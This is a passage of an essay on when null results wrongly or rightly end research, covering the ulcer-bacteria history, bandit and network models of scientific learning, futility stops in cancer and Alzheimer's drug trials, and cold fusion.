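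Pathologists stain slices of stomach because they are almost transparent under the microscope. Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin, the everyday stain, which shows the structure of tissue very well but these bacteria badly. Silver stains turn spiral bacteria black, and by the 1950s laboratories routinely used them to look for the spirochaete that causes syphilis. Palmer cited a paper by Freedberg and Barron that had already warned that the ordinary stain was unsuitable.

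The large sample gave Palmer's study statistical power and made it look convincing, but it did not make the method sound. If half of his subjects carried the bacteria, which is a modest guess for the 1950s, he missed all of about 590 carriers. His method is then unlikely to have detected more than one carrier in 200, and testing another thousand subjects would have produced only more negative results.

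The stain may not fully explain Palmer's count of exactly zero, since Warren first noticed the bacteria on an ordinary slide. Palmer was looking for spirochaetes, which are long and tightly coiled. *H. pylori* is short, with only one or two turns, so he may have seen some and not counted them. Marshall also pointed out that investigators had expected the human bacteria to resemble those of cats and monkeys. Those bacteria live in the acid-making upper part of the stomach, while the human ones live mostly in the antrum, the lower part, under a layer of mucus. Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributed.

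Palmer could have discovered the problem himself by staining one slide in twenty with silver, which would have added about 60 slides, roughly 30 of them from carriers. Testing his stain on a slide of monkey stomach would have been easier still, since Doenges had found spiral bacteria in all 43 of his monkeys. But the monkey bacteria are longer and perhaps easier to see, so passing that test would not have proved much.

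### Warren and Marshall

Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, recalls in *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori* (1999) that good stomach biopsies were unusual until the 1970s. Most specimens came from operations or autopsies, and any bacteria on the surface had disappeared. Then doctors began using the fibreoptic endoscope, a flexible viewing tube that can also take samples, and fresh pieces of stomach became some of the most common biopsies he saw.

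In June 1979 he noticed a thin blue line on the surface of an inflamed specimen and thought it was made of bacteria. His colleagues disagreed until he used a silver stain, which showed vast numbers of bacteria. Over the next two years he found them in almost half of all biopsies from the antrum, nearly always alongside gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). As a negative control, he searched the hospital's files for antral biopsies that had come back as normal and found 20. One had the bacteria, and it also had gastritis, which the original pathologist agreed he had missed.

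Marshall, a trainee in gastroenterology who needed a research project, joined him in 1981 after someone suggested he see "that pathologist who was trying to make gastritis into a bacterial infection". In 1982 they took biopsies from 100 patients who had come for endoscopy, and kept the laboratory results, endoscopy reports and questionnaires separate until a statistician had all of them. *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reported bacteria in 38 of the 40 patients with active gastritis and 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers.

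The choice of stain also made a large difference in the study. Of 96 patients tested with both silver and the Gram stain, another common dye for bacteria, 56 had visible bacteria. Silver showed them in 55 and Gram in 33.

Marshall and Warren nearly produced a false negative of their own. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days, which is sensible for most hospital samples. Over the Easter holiday a plate stayed in the incubator for six days, and colonies appeared. After that they waited four days and grew bacteria from 11 patients. Because the 34 failures shared one cause, they were little more evidence than a single failure.

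Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind couldn't prove that the bacteria caused ulcers. They had not planned to analyse the endoscopy reports, and were surprised by the link with ulcers when they did. Bacteria might also do well in a stomach that is already damaged, although the link with gastritis remained after they left out the 31 patients with ulcers. The *Lancet* held the paper for months because its editor couldn't find reviewers who believed it. Warren and Marshall asked Martin Skirrow, a British authority on related bacteria, for help, and his laboratory got similar results in a short series of its own. The *Lancet* published the paper unaltered in June 1984.

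According to Gleed's *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*, in late July Marshall drank a broth containing about a billion of the bacteria, became ill with acute gastritis and then cured himself. This is the best-known part of the story, but he was only one person and did not get an ulcer. A treatment trial provided much better evidence. In *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988) followed 100 patients who had both the infection and a duodenal ulcer. They randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of either cimetidine, which reduces acid, or a bismuth compound, which kills the bacteria, and also gave some patients in each group an antibiotic. Warren summarized the result by saying that ulcers came back if the bacteria did, "but rarely without".

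In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease* that every infected ulcer patient needs antibacterial drugs as well as drugs that reduce acid.

That was 15 years after Warren's first slide, and some of the delay was reasonable. Reducing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*. Ulcers tended to return once treatment stopped, but a doctor with a 90% success rate had little reason to look for another theory.

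### The two-armed bandit

Ulcer researchers could work on acid, which was already producing results, or on bacteria, which might produce better results or none. Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s as the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks worse costs money on average, but a player who never does so will never find out if the first impression was wrong.

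In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild applied this to a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how often customers will buy at each. He proved that even a shop that follows the best possible policy may settle permanently on the worse price. This can happen because a shop that values money now above money later reaches a point where further experiments cost more than they are likely to return.

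A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose an old method works half the time, and a new one is equally likely to work 60% or 40% of the time. Each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on how far failures outnumber successes. The best policy is to try the new method until failures outnumber successes by some number *d*, then return to the old method for good, because using the old method reveals nothing more about the new one.

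The player drops a good method if its failures ever outnumber its successes by *d*. Let *r* be the chance that failures ever outnumber successes by one. The first try fails with probability 0.4, which puts failures ahead by one. If it succeeds, with probability 0.6, the failures must then gain two, which has probability *r*². So *r* = 0.4 + 0.6*r*², which gives *r* = 2/3, and the chance that the player ever drops the method is (2/3)^*d*. The right value of *d* depends on the player's patience, meaning what a success in the next round is worth compared with one now.

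| Value of a success one round later | Lead of failures at which to stop | Belief that the new method is good on stopping | Chance of dropping a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% | 1% |

The impatient player in the top row drops the better method 44% of the time, even with the best available policy. More patient players drop it less often, but the chance never reaches zero. A scientist who needs results before a three-year grant runs out is probably closer to the top row, and a society that would benefit from a cure for centuries is closer to the bottom one. Dropping a method can therefore be the right decision for each scientist but the wrong one for everyone else.

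### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organizations learn, described a simpler version of the problem in 2001. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Someone who has a bad experience with an option avoids it, and so never has the later experiences that would correct the impression.

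An option that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1 is a good one, because it gains 0.2 per try on average. Searchers who quit at the first loss drop it after one try 40% of the time. Those who quit only if the first two tries both fail drop it after the second try 16% of the time. The second try takes almost no extra effort, but an automated loop that discards a change after one poor run skips it.

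The effect also distorts what people believe. Suppose 1,000 searchers try the option once, and only the winners try it again. After the first round, 400 have lost and put its value at −1. Of the 600 who continue, 360 win again and put it at +1, and 240 lose and put it at 0. The average estimate is (360 − 400)/1,000, or −0.04, so the group rates a good option as slightly bad, although each searcher has recorded the results correctly. Only bad luck causes lasting errors here, because anyone who overrates an option after good luck keeps using it and corrects the estimate.

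Sharing results helps a large group stay with a good option, but it can lead a small group to abandon it. If 1,000 searchers each try the option once and pool their results, they will see about 600 wins and carry on. If three searchers do the same and follow the majority, they will see at least two losses 35% of the time, and all three will quit. If they keep their results to themselves, each is more likely to quit, at 40%, but the chance that all three do is only about 6%. At least one is usually still trying the option and can tell the others later that it works.

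### Zollman's scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this effect with computer simulations. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he used a model from two economists. In 2010 he published a more general version, with the ulcer case as its main illustration.

In the 2010 version, a group of scientists chooses between two methods that succeed at different rates. Each scientist describes a method's likely success rate by two numbers, α and β, and expects it to work a fraction α/(α + β) of the time. At the start the computer draws both numbers at random between 0 and 4 for each method, so initial opinions are weak and varied. In every round:

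1. Each scientist picks the method that currently looks better to them, with no allowance for what they might learn from the other.
2. They try it 1,000 times and count the successes, *s*.
3. They add *s* to α and 1,000 − *s* to β for that method.
4. They do the same with the results of every colleague they are connected to.

Someone who starts at α = 1 and β = 3 expects a success rate of 25%. After one experiment with 500 successes in 1,000 trials, they expect 501/1,004, or just under 50%. A single experiment therefore outweighs the starting opinion, but only for the method they tried. Zollman gives the example of a scientist who thinks one method works 25% of the time and the other 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. The scientist uses the second method, finds that it works about as well as expected, and never has a reason to try the better one.

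Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In the cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds one scientist in the middle who exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everything. After 10,000 rounds he checked whether every scientist had settled on the better method. The cycle succeeded most often and the complete network least often. He then tried every possible network of up to six scientists, and on average the ones with more connections did worse.

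The reason is the same as for the three searchers. In the complete network, an unlucky run of results with the better method reaches everyone at once. Everyone drops the method, so no new evidence about it appears. In the cycle, the bad results spread slowly, so some scientists are still working on the better method when its results improve. Zollman found that less connected groups were more reliable but slower to agree.

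He also found that stubbornness could preserve diversity. When he let the starting numbers run up to 7,000, so that some scientists would hardly change their views for a thousand trials, the order reversed and the complete network did best. But if scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity until the evidence is good enough, and then needs to lose it.

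For ulcers, this meant that Palmer's study had been too influential. Zollman thought it was reasonable for individual researchers to believe a large, careful study, but that the field would have done better if fewer of them had read it or if more of them had refused to be convinced. He added that if both had happened, doctors might still be arguing about acid and bacteria today.

### How general the result is

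The simulations compare a method that works 50% of the time with one that works 49.9% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, a researcher would need about 3.9 million trials of each, or about 3,900 of the model's experiments, so it's not surprising that the simulated scientists are often misled. If the worse method worked 45% of the time, two experiments on each would be enough.

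*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied these settings and found that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of hard problems, where the two methods are nearly equal, the scientists are few and their experiments are small. Outside that range, everyone usually finds the better method whatever the network, and the complete network finds it sooner. Likewise, a group of 101 searchers who follow the majority would be misled only about 2% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues doubted that the model could guide real research communities, because a community rarely knows which situation it is in. They did accept that a period of diversity helps, a result that held across the models. Zollman's later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), calls the relation between networks and belief "quite complex".

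This criticism seems right in that nobody should hide results because of the model. It also limits what the model can explain about ulcers. If two theories lead to treatments that differ by a tenth of a percentage point, it matters little which one a field chooses. The treatments based on the bacterial and acid theories differed far more, because antibiotics could cure the disease and acid drugs could not. Palmer's null result also came from a faulty test, whereas in Zollman's model every test is sound and scientists are misled only by chance.

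### Whether Palmer stopped the field

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, draw the opposite lesson about communication, that information about ulcers spread too little. The warning about the stain was in print 14 years before Palmer's paper, and a reader who knew it could have discounted his result immediately. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague found that an antibiotic stopped urea from breaking down in the stomach, which pointed to bacteria, but they were interested in other diseases and ulcer specialists took no notice.

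Radomski and colleagues also asked whether there was still any research on bacteria and ulcers for Palmer's study to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and were able to analyse 162. Four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discusses the idea at any length. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appears in 145.

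A second search compared papers on peptic ulcer from 1943–53 and 1954–64. A word beginning with "bacter" also appeared in 10 of the 2,579 earlier papers and 13 of the 3,251 later ones, or 0.4% both times. The counts are tiny, and most of the ten earlier papers had nothing to do with bacteria as a cause, but there is no sign that the share collapsed after 1954.

The count may have missed some relevant papers, because the search covered only English-language work and 80 of the 186 entries it first returned had been indexed by software rather than people. Radomski and colleagues also had too little citation data to measure Palmer's influence directly. Still, Marshall and Warren wrote in 1984 that "until now a bacterial cause has not really been considered", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Palmer cut short a thriving line of research.

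The idea that bacteria cause ulcers had declined gradually, in large part because particular versions of it were wrong. In the 1900s Fenton Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his results. From about 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the source. His theory was influential for a time, but other researchers could not reproduce his ulcers either, surgeons could not remove every infected spot, and many people with infected teeth were healthy. Researchers had abandoned the theory by 1940. These failures were good evidence against gut bacteria and streptococci, weak evidence against bacteria in general, and no evidence about a species that nobody had yet managed to grow.

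Meanwhile, acid research was producing treatments. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular saying since 1910. In 1943 Lester Dragstedt introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Others blamed stress, and some looked for an "ulcer personality". By then many doctors thought that ulcers had several causes acting together, so they weren't choosing between two machines, as the scientists in Zollman's model do. They could take acid seriously and still consider other causes, but they no longer considered bacteria.

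Palmer's study therefore probably played a similar role to *Perceptrons*, giving people a reason to stay away from a subject that most had already left. It may have done harm later, and Marshall noted that nobody reopened the question when endoscopy arrived, but even this is hard to attribute to Palmer. When Warren's clinical colleagues told him that sending stomach biopsies for culture was ridiculous, they said doctors had known for 100 years that no bacteria grew there, a belief much older than Palmer's paper.

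Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which fast communication killed a good theory, partly because when many people read an error, many can criticize it. Their objection applies less to the hot stove effect than to Zollman's network. Early failures made bacteria look unpromising, few people looked again, and for decades almost no new evidence came in. Steer and Colin-Jones did see bacteria in 80% of their stomach-ulcer patients in 1975, but they thought the bacteria might be contaminants, and the observation was forgotten. Warren did not set out to test the bacterial theory either. He could observe the bacteria without seeking them out because doctors were already sending him stomach tissue for other reasons.

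## Two melanoma drugs and a trial stopped early

Large drug trials often have a rule, written before they start, for stopping early if the drug has little chance of success. An independent board reviews the results so far at planned points and advises the company whether to stop. In 2008 a board advised stopping a trial of tremelimumab, Pfizer's antibody for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread. At the time, Medarex and Bristol-Myers Squibb were testing ipilimumab, an antibody against the same target. Ipilimumab lengthened patients' lives, and US regulators approved it in 2011.

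Both antibodies block CTLA-4, a protein on the immune system's T cells that keeps them from overreacting. Blocking it lets T cells attack a tumour harder, but they sometimes also attack the patient's skin and gut, so rashes and diarrhoea are common side effects. The drugs act on the immune system and not directly on the tumour, so any benefit takes time to appear, and a tumour may grow before it shrinks.

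Early results gave little reason to prefer one drug to the other. In a mid-stage trial of each, independent reviewers found that tumours had shrunk substantially in 6.6% of patients on tremelimumab and 5.8% on ipilimumab. Both trials aimed to show a rate above 10%, and neither did.

### Tremelimumab's trial

*Phase III Randomized Clinical Trial Comparing Tremelimumab With Standard-of-Care Chemotherapy* (Ribas, Kefford and colleagues, 2013) reported the large trial that followed, which Pfizer funded. Between March 2006 and July 2007 the investigators randomly assigned 655 patients to tremelimumab every 90 days or to standard chemotherapy. They compared survival by the hazard ratio, which is the death rate among surviving patients on tremelimumab divided by the rate among surviving patients on chemotherapy. The trial was to run until 537 patients had died, which gave it 90% power to detect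 a ratio of 0.75, meaning that patients on tremelimumab were dying at three-quarters of the rate of those on chemotherapy.

The plan included two early looks at the data, called interim analyses, after about a third and two-thirds of the deaths. Each had a futility boundary, a result weak enough for the board to advise stopping the trial. At the second analysis, on 28 March 2008, 340 patients had died. Median survival was 11.8 months on tremelimumab and 10.7 on chemotherapy, and the hazard ratio was 0.96. The board judged that the result had crossed the boundary.

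The usual way to see how bad such a position is, which Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, set out in detail, is to calculate conditional power. This is the chance that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come:

conditional power = Φ( (√*t* × *z* + θ(1 − *t*) − *c*) / √(1 − *t*) )

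Here *t* is the number of deaths so far as a share of the number planned for the final analysis, and *z* is the effect so far divided by its standard error. The final *z* must reach *c* for significance, and θ is the expected final *z* if the assumed effect is real. Φ(*x*) is the proportion of the standard normal distribution below *x*.

For tremelimumab, *t* was 340/537, or 0.63, and the reported P value of 0.73 corresponds to a *z* of about 0.35. The trial's significance level put *c* at 2.0, and its 90% power put θ at 3.29. The data so far therefore contributed √0.63 × 0.35, or 0.27, to the final score. If the remaining deaths showed the effect Pfizer had hoped for, they would on average add another 3.29 × 0.37, or 1.21, for a total of 1.48, which is 0.52 short of the target of 2.0. Chance variation in the remaining deaths has a standard deviation of 0.61, so the trial would still have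 reached the target about 19% of the time. If the remaining deaths continued the trend so far, the chance was about 0.5%.

Statisticians usually consider stopping a trial when conditional power falls to 20% or lower. The tremelimumab trial used a different method to set its stopping boundary, but its chances of success were poor even under the hopeful assumption.

The choice of assumption matters much more in other trials. LUME-Lung 2 tested nintedanib, a lung cancer drug, with a rule that allowed stopping if conditional power under the current trend fell below 20%. In March 2011 the figure was 10%, and the monitoring board recommended that the investigators stop enrolling patients. When they analysed the data the next year, the drug had a statistically significant benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 for the cancer getting worse or the patient dying. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recalculated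 the conditional power using the effect that the trial had been designed to detect:

| Trial | Share of planned events seen | *z* at the look | Conditional power, original effect | Conditional power, current trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremelimumab | 63% | 0.35 | 19% | 0.5% |
| LUME-Lung 2 | 49% | 0.73 | 62% | 10% |

They recommend using the original effect for the main calculation, because the trend partway through a trial is very noisy. A trial with 90% power that applies the 20% rule to the current trend at six evenly spaced looks will miss a real effect 31% of the time, instead of 10%. If it uses the original effect, it will miss a real effect at most 12.5% of the time, however often the board looks. But the original effect may be wishful thinking. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* covers 52 trials stopped for futility. Many of those decisions look reasonable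 if the current trend was accurate, but often not if the original hypothesis was still credible.

### What happened after the look

The investigators kept following the tremelimumab patients, so it is possible to check the board's forecast. By October 2010, 534 patients had died. Median survival was 12.6 months on tremelimumab and 10.7 on chemotherapy, the hazard ratio was 0.88, and the P value was 0.127. The final *z* was therefore about 1.53, close to the 1.48 that the hopeful assumption had projected. Subtracting the results of the second look leaves a hazard ratio of roughly 0.75 for the 194 later deaths, which is the effect Pfizer had designed the trial to find. (So few deaths leave a wide margin, from about 0.56 to just under 1.)

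The board correctly predicted that the trial would fail, but the failure was weak evidence that the drug had no effect. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues distinguish whether a null result is likely from whether it would be informative. With 534 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for tremelimumab's hazard ratio runs from about 0.74 to 1.04. That range includes both the hoped-for effect and a slight harm, so Altman and Bland would not have called the trial negative.

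Other results also suggested that the drug helped a minority of patients a great deal. Similar shares of patients responded to tremelimumab (10.7%) and chemotherapy (9.8%), but half of the tremelimumab responses lasted at least 35.8 months from the start of the trial, against 13.7 months for chemotherapy. The difference in duration is suggestive at best, because a comparison of only the patients who responded is not protected by random assignment. After three years, 20.7% of the tremelimumab group and 17.0% of the chemotherapy group were alive.

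Ribas and colleagues also think the comparison group had access to a similar treatment, ipilimumab, which was becoming available through other trials and an early-access programme. Of the chemotherapy patients, 14% reported taking it, or about 16% including those who joined a blinded trial of it, which Ribas and colleagues consider an underestimate. If 16% of the comparison group gained as much as patients on tremelimumab, a true ratio of 0.75 would appear as about 0.79, and the trial's power would fall from 90% to about 79%. If 30% did, power would be about 63%. That is a serious loss, but the trial would still have been more likely than not to succeed, so ipilimumab use can't be the whole explanation.

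### Curves that separate late

Researchers planning survival trials usually assume a constant hazard ratio, meaning that the drug lowers the death rate by the same proportion throughout the trial. If so, the curves showing the share of patients still alive in each group separate immediately. With drugs that remove restraints on the immune system, the curves often overlap for several months before they separate.

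The early deaths then dilute the result. If the true hazard ratio is 1 for the first three months and 0.75 afterwards, the measured ratio is roughly 0.75^(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of deaths in those first three months. The measured ratio is 0.87 if half the deaths were early and 0.79 if a fifth were. An interim look has a higher share of early deaths because many patients joined recently and have not been followed for long. It therefore underestimates the drug's eventual benefit, even when the statistics are correct.

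Chen (2013), in *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology*, simulated 10,000 trials for each of several patterns of survival. Chen worked at Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had an interest in the answer, but the simulation is simple enough to check. A trial with 90% power under a constant hazard ratio of 0.75 had 70% power if the drug took three months to start working. With an interim analysis after half the planned deaths, the chance of wrongly stopping an effective drug for futility rose from 1% to 8%, and the chance of stopping early because the drug was clearly working fell from 25% to 6%. Most of the damage came from the early months without benefit, which diluted the drug's average effect. A company can offset this by enrolling more patients and waiting longer.

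Some companies have abandoned futility looks, according to *Adaptive Design with Bayesian Informed Interim Decisions*. That seems an overreaction, because in simulations with delayed effects, cautious futility rules lose almost no power, and they still spare patients from drugs that don't work.

A delay in the drug's effect probably explains only part of what the board saw in 2008. If patients had joined the tremelimumab trial steadily and died at the rate of the chemotherapy group, about 30% of the deaths by March 2008 would have come within three months of joining. A drug that began working as hoped only after those three months should have shown a ratio of about 0.82, but the observed ratio was 0.96. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so bad luck could easily explain it, along with some effect from the chemotherapy patients who took ipilimumab.

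### Ipilimumab's trial

Medarex and Bristol-Myers Squibb originally planned to judge ipilimumab's large trial by how many patients' tumours shrank. In 2007, three other studies that measured response rates gave disappointing results, according to BioWorld, and the next year the companies decided to measure survival instead. The change became formal in January 2009, after the last patient had enrolled.

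Changing a trial's main measure partway through is normally suspicious, since a company could switch to whichever measure looks best. The change is less worrying here because the trial was still blinded, the reasons for it came mainly from other studies, and death is hard to misjudge.

The trial enrolled 676 patients whose melanoma had worsened despite earlier treatment. Three in five received ipilimumab with an experimental vaccine called gp100, one in five ipilimumab alone, and one in five the vaccine alone. Median survival was 10.0 months with the combination, 10.1 with ipilimumab alone and 6.4 with the vaccine alone. Compared with the vaccine alone, the hazard ratio for death was 0.68 for the combination and 0.66 for ipilimumab alone. After a year, 45.6% of the patients on ipilimumab alone were alive, compared with 25.3% on the vaccine alone. The drugs killed 14 people, 2.1% of those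 treated.

Anyone judging ipilimumab by its early effect on tumours could easily have dropped it. Tumours shrank in only 5.7% of patients on the combination and 10.9% on ipilimumab alone. The median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was about 2.8 months in all three groups, because about half the patients had worsened by the first scan at 12 weeks. Survival was also similar across the groups for the first three or four months.

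The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ipilimumab on 25 March 2011 (SITC, *FDA Approves Ipilimumab, Major Breakthrough in Cancer Immunotherapy*, 2011). *Pooled Analysis of Long-Term Survival Data* (Schadendorf, Hodi and colleagues, 2015) later combined results from 1,861 patients who had taken the drug. About 22% were alive after three years, and the survival curve was nearly flat from then on, with some patients followed for ten years. The pooled data have no comparison group, so they cannot show how large the benefit was, but a drug that helps a few people for a very long time would produce a curve like this.

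Researchers have not settled why ipilimumab succeeded and tremelimumab failed. The tremelimumab trial excluded patients with high blood levels of lactate dehydrogenase, a sign of a poor outlook, and Ribas and colleagues suspect this improved the chemotherapy group's results. Patients also received tremelimumab less often, every 90 days instead of every three weeks. *Anti-CTLA4 monoclonal antibodies* gives the schedule little weight because response rates were similar in the earlier trials, but response rates had not revealed ipilimumab's effect on survival either. The two drugs may also be equally good. If their true hazard ratios were the same, trials of these sizes would still find ratios as far apart as 0.88 and 0.68 about 7% of the time.

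In 2011 MedImmune, part of AstraZeneca, took over most of the rights to tremelimumab, according to The Antibody Society. The company tried it in liver cancer, as a single large dose at the start of treatment with durvalumab, an antibody that blocks another of the immune system's brakes. Median survival was 16.4 months, compared with 13.8 on sorafenib, an established drug, and the hazard ratio was 0.78, according to *Current Status of Multidisciplinary Treatment Strategies for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. The FDA approved the combination on 21 October 2022, according to an announcement by Pazdur, the head of its cancer centre. This does not show that Pfizer's melanoma trial missed a real benefit, because the cancer, the dose and the partner drug were all different, and the comparison with sorafenib doesn't separate tremelimumab's contribution from durvalumab's.

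### Aducanumab

If a futility stop can hide a drug that works, a company has a reason to reconsider the drug when later data look better. Biogen did so with aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 it began two almost identical trials in people with early-stage disease, EMERGE with 1,643 participants and ENGAGE with 1,653. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, Biogen ended both in March 2019 after a planned futility analysis of their combined data. Only 874 people had completed EMERGE and 938 had completed ENGAGE.

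Biogen then collected three more months of data and analysed the trials separately. In October 2019 it announced that EMERGE had succeeded at the high dose, where patients declined 22% less than those on placebo on a standard dementia scale. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that the high-dose group in ENGAGE did slightly worse than the placebo group.

Biogen said the futility analysis had used a smaller data set and a less accurate method. Its researchers also pointed to dosing. Changes to the plan during the trials had allowed more patients to reach the full dose, and the two trials had enrolled at different speeds, so 29% of patients reached it in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE, according to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*. Dosing is a legitimate auxiliary assumption to question, but this difference looks too small to explain the results. If the benefit were proportional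 to the share of patients on the full dose, a 22% slowing in EMERGE would imply about 17% in ENGAGE, but high-dose patients in ENGAGE did no better than those on placebo.

Suppose the two trials were truly alike. If the drug did nothing, the chance that one trial would succeed while the other's estimate favoured the control group is roughly 1 in 40. The chance is also about 1 in 40 if the drug had a small effect that gave each trial 50% power, but about 1 in 900 if it had a large effect that gave each trial 90% power. Together, the results are therefore strong evidence against a large effect, but they don't favour a small effect over none.

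Critics objected mainly that Biogen had chosen its analyses after seeing the data. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* argues that such analyses should be used to suggest hypotheses, not to decide whether a drug works. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against aducanumab and one abstained. They cited the conflicting trials and the risk of brain swelling, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*.

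The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it removed plaques. The agency used a programme that accepts an indirect marker of benefit while the company runs another trial to confirm that patients do better. Three advisers resigned. European and Japanese regulators refused approval that December, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomized trials.

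Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue aducanumab. It said it was shifting its resources and denied any concern about safety or effectiveness, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. AstraZeneca had run a new randomized trial before it asked for approval of tremelimumab, whereas Biogen had asked for approval of aducanumab based on the two trials it had stopped. The trial meant to confirm aducanumab's benefit ended when the drug was discontinued.

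## Cold fusion and the ideas that were rightly dropped

Aducanumab's two trials contradicted each other, so people could reasonably disagree about what the drug did. The tests that ended most research on cold fusion left much less room for disagreement. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a jar of water at room temperature. By November a government panel had advised against any special funding for the subject, and no laboratory has since found a version of the experiment that others can reliably repeat.

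Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) in place of ordinary hydrogen. They used palladium for the negative electrode because it soaks up large amounts of hydrogen, and they thought it had squeezed the deuterium nuclei close enough together to fuse. Their main evidence was heat beyond what the electricity and the chemistry could explain. They reported this excess in nine cells, where it ranged from 5% to 111% of the input power.

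The equipment was cheap, and other scientists tried to repeat the experiment within hours. The panel's report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), estimated that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on these attempts. Physicists were sceptical from the start. Deuterium atoms in palladium are more than twice as far apart as the pairs in ordinary deuterium gas, and the panel calculated that a mass of that gas equal to the sun's would produce about one fusion a year. A similar claim had also been made in the late 1920s, when two German scientists, Paneth and Peters, reported that palladium turned hydrogen into helium. They later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

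### Thirteen groups without heat and five with it

The panel found 18 groups with published or forthcoming heat measurements, of which five reported excess heat and 13 did not. This count doesn't settle much, because heat was hard to measure accurately and the streptokinase trials went 19 to 5 against a drug that worked.

Electrolysis splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen. In an open cell both gases escape and carry energy away. To allow for this, experimenters added 1.53 volts times the current to the heat they measured, assuming that none of the gas had recombined inside the cell. A cell running at 4 volts and 1 amp takes in 4 watts, and the correction is 1.53 watts. If a fifth of the gas recombines, the cell will appear to produce about 0.31 watts of excess heat, or 8% of the input. Most of the claimed excesses were well below the correction. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and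 2004 DOE Reports*, notes that most of the positive results came from open cells. Most experimenters who used closed cells, which recombine all the gas and need no correction, found no excess.

Recombination probably doesn't explain all the reported heat. A few laboratories reported short bursts of heat that the panel could not attribute to calibration errors and left unexplained.

Believers blamed the 13 failures on the wrong palladium, electrodes of the wrong size, short runs or weak currents. These were reasonable assumptions to question, and the panel could check them against the results of the five successful groups. Those groups had used many kinds of palladium. Some had reported heat at much lower currents than the unsuccessful groups used, and several had seen heat within hours. When a successful group gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, that laboratory usually saw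 no heat.

### The missing neutrons

Heat was weaker evidence than the nuclear products of fusion, which are far easier to detect than a few per cent of extra warmth. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they make a light form of helium and a neutron, and about half the time they make tritium (radioactive hydrogen) and a proton. About once in ten million times they make ordinary helium and a gamma ray. One watt of fusion would therefore produce nearly 10¹² neutrons a second, enough to give a fatal dose within hours to anyone standing a metre away.

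Fleischmann and Pons reported neutrons, but a billion times too few to account for the heat they reported, and even those were an error. They had inferred the neutrons from a peak in their gamma-ray readings. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the signal from a real neutron source and pointed out that the reported peak was narrower than such a detector can produce. Physicists at the University of Utah then monitored several cells in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above background. *Baltimore Cold Fusion Sessions Abstracts* includes a report from a University of Rochester group that ran a similar cell for five days and set an upper limit on the neutron rate 40,000 times below what Fleischmann and Pons had claimed.

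A believer could still reply that fusion inside palladium follows some unfamiliar route that produces no neutrons. But every route has to leave something behind:

| If the fusion makes | Expected signal | Most that the tests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 9 × 10¹¹ neutrons a second per watt | 1 neutron a second from any cell in Pons's laboratory |
| Only tritium | About 10⁸ neutrons a second per watt, as the tritium strikes nearby deuterium | 1 neutron a second from the same cells |
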